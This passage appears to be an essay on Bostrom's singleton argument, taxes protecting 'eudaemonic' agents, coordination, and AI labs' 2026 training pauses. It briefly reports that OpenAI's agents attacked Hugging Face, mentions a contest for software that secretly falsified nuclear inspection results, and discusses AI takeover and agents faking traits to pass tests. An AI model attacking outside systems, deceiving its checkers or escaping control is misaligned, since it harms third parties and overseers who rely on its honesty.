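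In the earlier example, a mind spent 10 units of computing on its accounts and 10 on choosing its next project. Delegating the accounts took 5 units, and delegating the choice took 8 once connections were faster. With a tax of 3 units per delegated task, the accounts take 8 units and are still worth delegating, but the choice takes 11, so the mind keeps choosing for itself. Bostrom wants this result, but it happens only because delegating the faculty worth protecting also saves the least computing. If better software let the mind delegate the choice for 4 units, only a tax above 6 units would discourage it, and a uniform tax of that size would also end the delegation of accounts. Legislators would have to set a separate rate for each faculty, which would require a view about which faculties matter.

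A state could also tax growth directly. The reinvestors save their whole 5% return, so a tax of a fifth of it lowers their growth to 4%, the same as the spenders', and both groups keep the shares they have. If the state gives the revenue to the spenders and they save it, a lower tax is enough. Let *r* be the reinvestors' share of all wealth and *T* the yearly tax on each dollar they own. The spenders then receive *T* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) for each dollar they own, and the two groups grow equally fast when

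0.05 − *T* = 0.04 + *T* × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

This simplifies to *T* = 0.01 × (1 − *r*). When the reinvestors own half of everything, the tax is 0.5% of their wealth, or a tenth of their return. When they own 99%, it is 0.01% of their wealth, or a five-hundredth of their return. The smaller the group of spenders, the less the reinvestors pay to keep it going.

### Deciding who qualifies

Unlike the neutral dividend, the equalising tax requires officials to sort people into two groups. In practice, they would have to judge which spending makes a life worthwhile, which is harder than in the example, where the spenders simply save less. They might have to rule on a man who studies religious texts all day, an em that loves its job and wants no holidays, and a company that buys paintings to resell them. Bostrom's definition also requires consciousness, and nobody has a reliable test for that in software.

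The tax also gives every reinvestor a reason to look like a spender. When each group owns half of all wealth, the reinvestors pay 0.5% a year and the spenders receive 0.5%, so changing category is worth 1% of an agent's wealth a year. A reinvestor with $10 million would gain $100,000 a year, so it would profit from paying a string quartet $20,000 a year if that were enough to qualify. Its wealth would then grow at 5.3%, while the wealth of honest spenders and honest reinvestors grows at 4.5%. Selection favours agents that do the minimum needed to pass the test. As more of them pass, fewer agents pay the tax and more claim the subsidy, until the fund is nearly empty.

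Such imitation isn't always bad, since the quartet does get to play, but it defeats the policy when the test measures something other than what people value. For example, a mind without feelings might learn to describe feelings convincingly. Bostrom's auditors, who would inspect minds directly, could probably confirm how many hours a mind spends at play, but they couldn't confirm that it enjoys them without knowing what consciousness looks like in a file.

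The state could avoid the sorting with a cap on growth, taking any increase in a person's wealth above 4% a year. The reinvestors would lose the excess, so they might as well spend it on something they enjoy. They couldn't escape the cap by splitting their wealth into smaller holdings, as they could with a levy on size. But a 4% cap protects only people who save as much as the spenders do. A group that spent half its 5% return would grow at 2.5% and still lose share. The cap would also penalise an inventor whose business doubled in a year, and the economy would grow one percentage point more slowly than a neighbouring economy without the cap.

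### Why Bostrom wants one authority

Bostrom's argument for a singleton, a single authority over the whole world, starts from competition between countries. A country can use taxes and subsidies to favour a way of life among its own agents, but if this slows its growth, countries without such a policy will outgrow it. Selection then acts between countries instead of within them. Either the country gives up the policy, or the way of life it favours becomes marginal or disappears. Bostrom makes an exception for eudaemonic activities that raise productivity, but those would need no protection.

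The more the country protects, the faster this happens. The tax and subsidy above lower the whole economy's growth by one percentage point times the spenders' share of wealth. The table shows how long a rival that protects nobody would take to double in size relative to such a country, both in the slow economy and in the fast one, where spenders still use a fifth of their return.

| Spenders' protected share | Years to double, 5% returns | Years to double, 100% returns |
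|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 | 350 |
| 10% | 690 | 35 |
| 50% | 140 | 7 |
| 90% | 77 | 4 |

So the argument is strong when protection is generous or the economy grows very fast. A country content for eudaemonic agents to hold 1% of its wealth could maintain that share for thousands of years at ordinary growth rates. That wouldn't satisfy Bostrom, who wants them to hold as much as possible.

A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can choose slower growth without losing out to a rival. Bostrom's term covers a world state, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance of the leading powers, and even a moral code that everyone shared and that provided for its own enforcement. He thinks a singleton could be fairly minimal and hardly disrupt anyone's life. It could allow new ways of living, because it could still step in if one became dangerous. It could also leave most non-eudaemonic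 agents alone and act only against those that threatened to take over the eudaemonic agents' niche.

The claim about minimalism is less convincing than the claim about rivals. Few laws don't necessarily mean little supervision. A singleton that waits to see which experiments turn out badly must find out in time to act, which could be difficult because Bostrom expects a population of emulations to double within days. He says that better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to build. He also thinks a singleton would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, perhaps with separate tax codes for the two types of agent and a ban on the most dangerous ones.

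Enforcing laws in space would require even stronger measures. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep its laws in force across the galaxy by giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey them and requiring settlers to pass this desire on to their descendants. Even if the law were short, this would fix part of what everyone wants.

### Three ways out

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each prevent a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers the first and much of the second, since it includes stable alliances. A strong defensive advantage is an alternative to a singleton, because a community that nobody can conquer can carry on as before even if its rivals outgrow it.

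The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean may be an example. Farmers couldn't reach the most remote islands until navigation improved, so some foragers kept their way of life without a treaty or a government to protect it. But their safety depended on the limits of other people's ships, and any community that relies on defence is vulnerable if someone invents a better weapon. Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another. People would have to give up a good deal before then to have anything left, and he isn't sure they would. Defence also protects only what a community already holds, so Hanson's settlers could still take every unclaimed star.

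Coordination can work without a single authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. States later cooperated to limit CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer.

Agreement is harder when the parties can't check one another or guarantee their own future behaviour. Assadi reports a proposal that countries should deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose them if they break it, and another that rivals should build machines together to enforce their agreements. He illustrates the danger of relying on such machines with a 2015 programming contest about nuclear inspections, in which contestants had to write software that appeared to work correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program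 changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Bostrom sees a long trend towards larger political units, with a singleton as its logical end point. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a singleton that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life. He also considers how one might arise by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% today to 95%. A singleton formed this way would belong to the winner of the competition it was supposed to control.

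Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of a future that competition decides:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both)

Assadi doesn't supply numbers. Someone who puts each factor at 70% gets a bound of about 34%. To get below 5% with three equal factors, they would have to think each condition about 63% likely, given that the earlier ones failed. Assadi would reduce the result by the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. The formula is useful mostly for showing which guesses people disagree about. It also assumes that competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions fail.

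### A test among AI companies

Rival AI companies offer a small test of Bostrom's claim that restraint can't last among competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom's argument predicts this, since the company made its caution depend on how far behind its rivals were.

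The rest of the year fits the argument less well. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

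On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused it. The article also reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

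These pauses show that companies in a close race can exercise some restraint, but not that the restraint lasts. OpenAI's August pause came after its own agents had broken into another company, when carrying on as before could have harmed OpenAI too. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because the company chose it without an emergency, but it was only six weeks long. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also began covering the company with a favourable rating that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

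Amodei says voluntary steps aren't enough and that only a law can make everyone comply. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. This wait could set a company back much more than Anthropic's own delay. Suppose a rival's systems double in some useful measure every four months. A company that pauses once for six weeks falls about a fifth behind and then keeps pace. But if a new generation of models takes six months and the wait adds to that, a 60-day wait cuts a company's rate of progress by a quarter, and a 90-day wait by a third. A company that waited while its rivals didn't would fall further behind every year, like the spenders.

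OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They also want the whole industry to agree on common safety rules, because they think cautious companies will otherwise lose to reckless ones. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both accept Bostrom's reasoning about rivals, and expect rules to hold only if they bind competitors too.

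A private agreement to slow down might be illegal, because competitors who make one can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. By 2 December, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had joined the calls for limits on advanced AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

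David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the market leaders would write rules to keep out newcomers. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He thinks capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching this debate closely. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that slower progress would also save the labs money, since each new model costs far more than the last. His point weakens the proposals as evidence that companies will sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

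A law in the United States would not end the competition either. It would bind American labs but not foreign ones, so the same question would arise between countries, as Bostrom says it must. But only a few powers would be involved, and Assadi thinks promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

### Too little control or too much

An authority strong enough to stop a harmful kind of competition could stop almost anything else. Carlsmith describes a choice between two frightening prospects, a world where nobody can restrain the agents that win by giving up everything good and a world where somebody has that power. Restraining those agents might require limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and weapons, enforced before the agents became strong. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they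 would overthrow him.

Supporters of control tend to compare realistic competition with an ideal authority. Carlsmith warns that the authority they get may be worse than that. Even if it isn't tyrannical, an authority with no rivals can become incompetent and block newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do, and it can stop people from exploring and learning.

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide totalitarian state might last. Such a state would have no freer neighbour for its people to envy and no competitor to fall behind. It could stagnate without harming itself, and stagnation might even make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only dangerous changes. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some dangers but might increase others, including permanent, worldwide oppression.

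Carlsmith says his answer so far is to find the right mix of freedom and control, which he admits is a bit boring. The arithmetic makes this slightly more definite. When agents grow as slowly as the reinvestors in the first example, a mistaken decision to wait can be corrected over generations, but a mistaken decision to create an unchallengeable authority may be permanent. When minds can copy themselves within days, there is no time to wait. This makes a strong case for settling the rules on copying early and leaving slower kinds of selection alone for now.

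### Neutral rules, floors and planned outcomes

The economist Viktor Vanberg's work is a good answer to the objection that any such rule interferes with an otherwise natural result. Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, argued that there is no market as such, only people dealing with one another under particular rules. In a later essay, he compared competition to a tennis tournament. Someone who knows the rules of tennis can predict what skills the winners will have, but can predict almost nothing without them. A legal order that protects only property and contract also has typical winners, so choosing that order means choosing what competition rewards. In this case, it rewards being good at saving and, where copying is possible, at copying oneself.

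The economist Friedrich Hayek argued both that people should improve their institutions and that they can't direct social evolution. Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, reconciles the two claims by separating rules that set the terms of competition from measures that steer it towards a result chosen beforehand. He thinks Hayek's objections apply only to the steering.

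The rules in this section need one more category, because some of them single out a type of agent without fixing the overall result.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | A ban on theft, an equal dividend, a waiting period for every new AI model | Whether someone did a particular thing |
| Floor or ban | A minimum share of wealth for eudaemonic agents, a ban on power-maximising agents | Whether an agent belongs to one class |
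| Planned outcome | A tax that keeps every group's share fixed, one standard personality for all settlers | Whether the whole population has the right make-up |

Suppose everyone obeys the rules and the spenders' share of wealth still shrinks. Under a neutral rule, officials have nothing to correct. If the law guarantees the spenders a tenth of all wealth, officials intervene only when the spenders' share falls that low. If the law is meant to keep the spenders at their original 99%, officials intervene immediately and continue indefinitely.

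Guaranteeing the spenders a floor of a tenth of all wealth would require no intervention for about 680 years. After that, an annual tax of 0.1% on the reinvestors' wealth would keep the spenders' share at a tenth, and the whole economy would grow at 4.9% instead of 5%. A floor would therefore cost much less than a planned outcome, but it would be no easier to police. Passing as a spender would still be worth 1% of an agent's wealth a year, as much as under the more ambitious tax. The spenders' fund would also be so small that claims on it would double if agents with only a ninth of the reinvestors' wealth passed the test.

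Bostrom's policy could set a floor that keeps the holdings of eudaemonic agents above zero, or it could aim to maximise them. Maximising their holdings is a planned outcome with no natural stopping point, since officials could always do more for the favoured type. Both versions write a goal into law, but a floor leaves most of the future undecided.

Amodei's waiting period applies whatever AI companies want, and an inspector could enforce it by checking dates. Letting the government block a dangerous model is closer to a ban on one class of agent. So is OpenAI's limit on intelligence, though it defines the class by ability rather than values. Ability should be easier to measure than values, but it is still difficult. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity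 differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Vanberg also proposes judging rules by whether the people who live under them find them desirable. He draws on Hayek's suggestion that people should choose the society they would prefer if chance decided their place in it. This test works badly when selection changes the people. Ems picked for their contentment would probably approve of the rules that produced them. The people choosing the rules today might not, and the test doesn't settle whose approval counts.

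Hayek's strongest argument against a singleton is that it could choose the wrong rules, since nobody knows in advance which rules are best. Vanberg concludes that rules should compete too, and Hayek objected above all to an authority with exclusive power to stop others from trying something different. Bostrom can reply that a singleton could let its provinces experiment with almost everything, but it couldn't let them experiment with its own constitution. If that constitution protected the wrong agents, people would have no outside country where they could see a better alternative.
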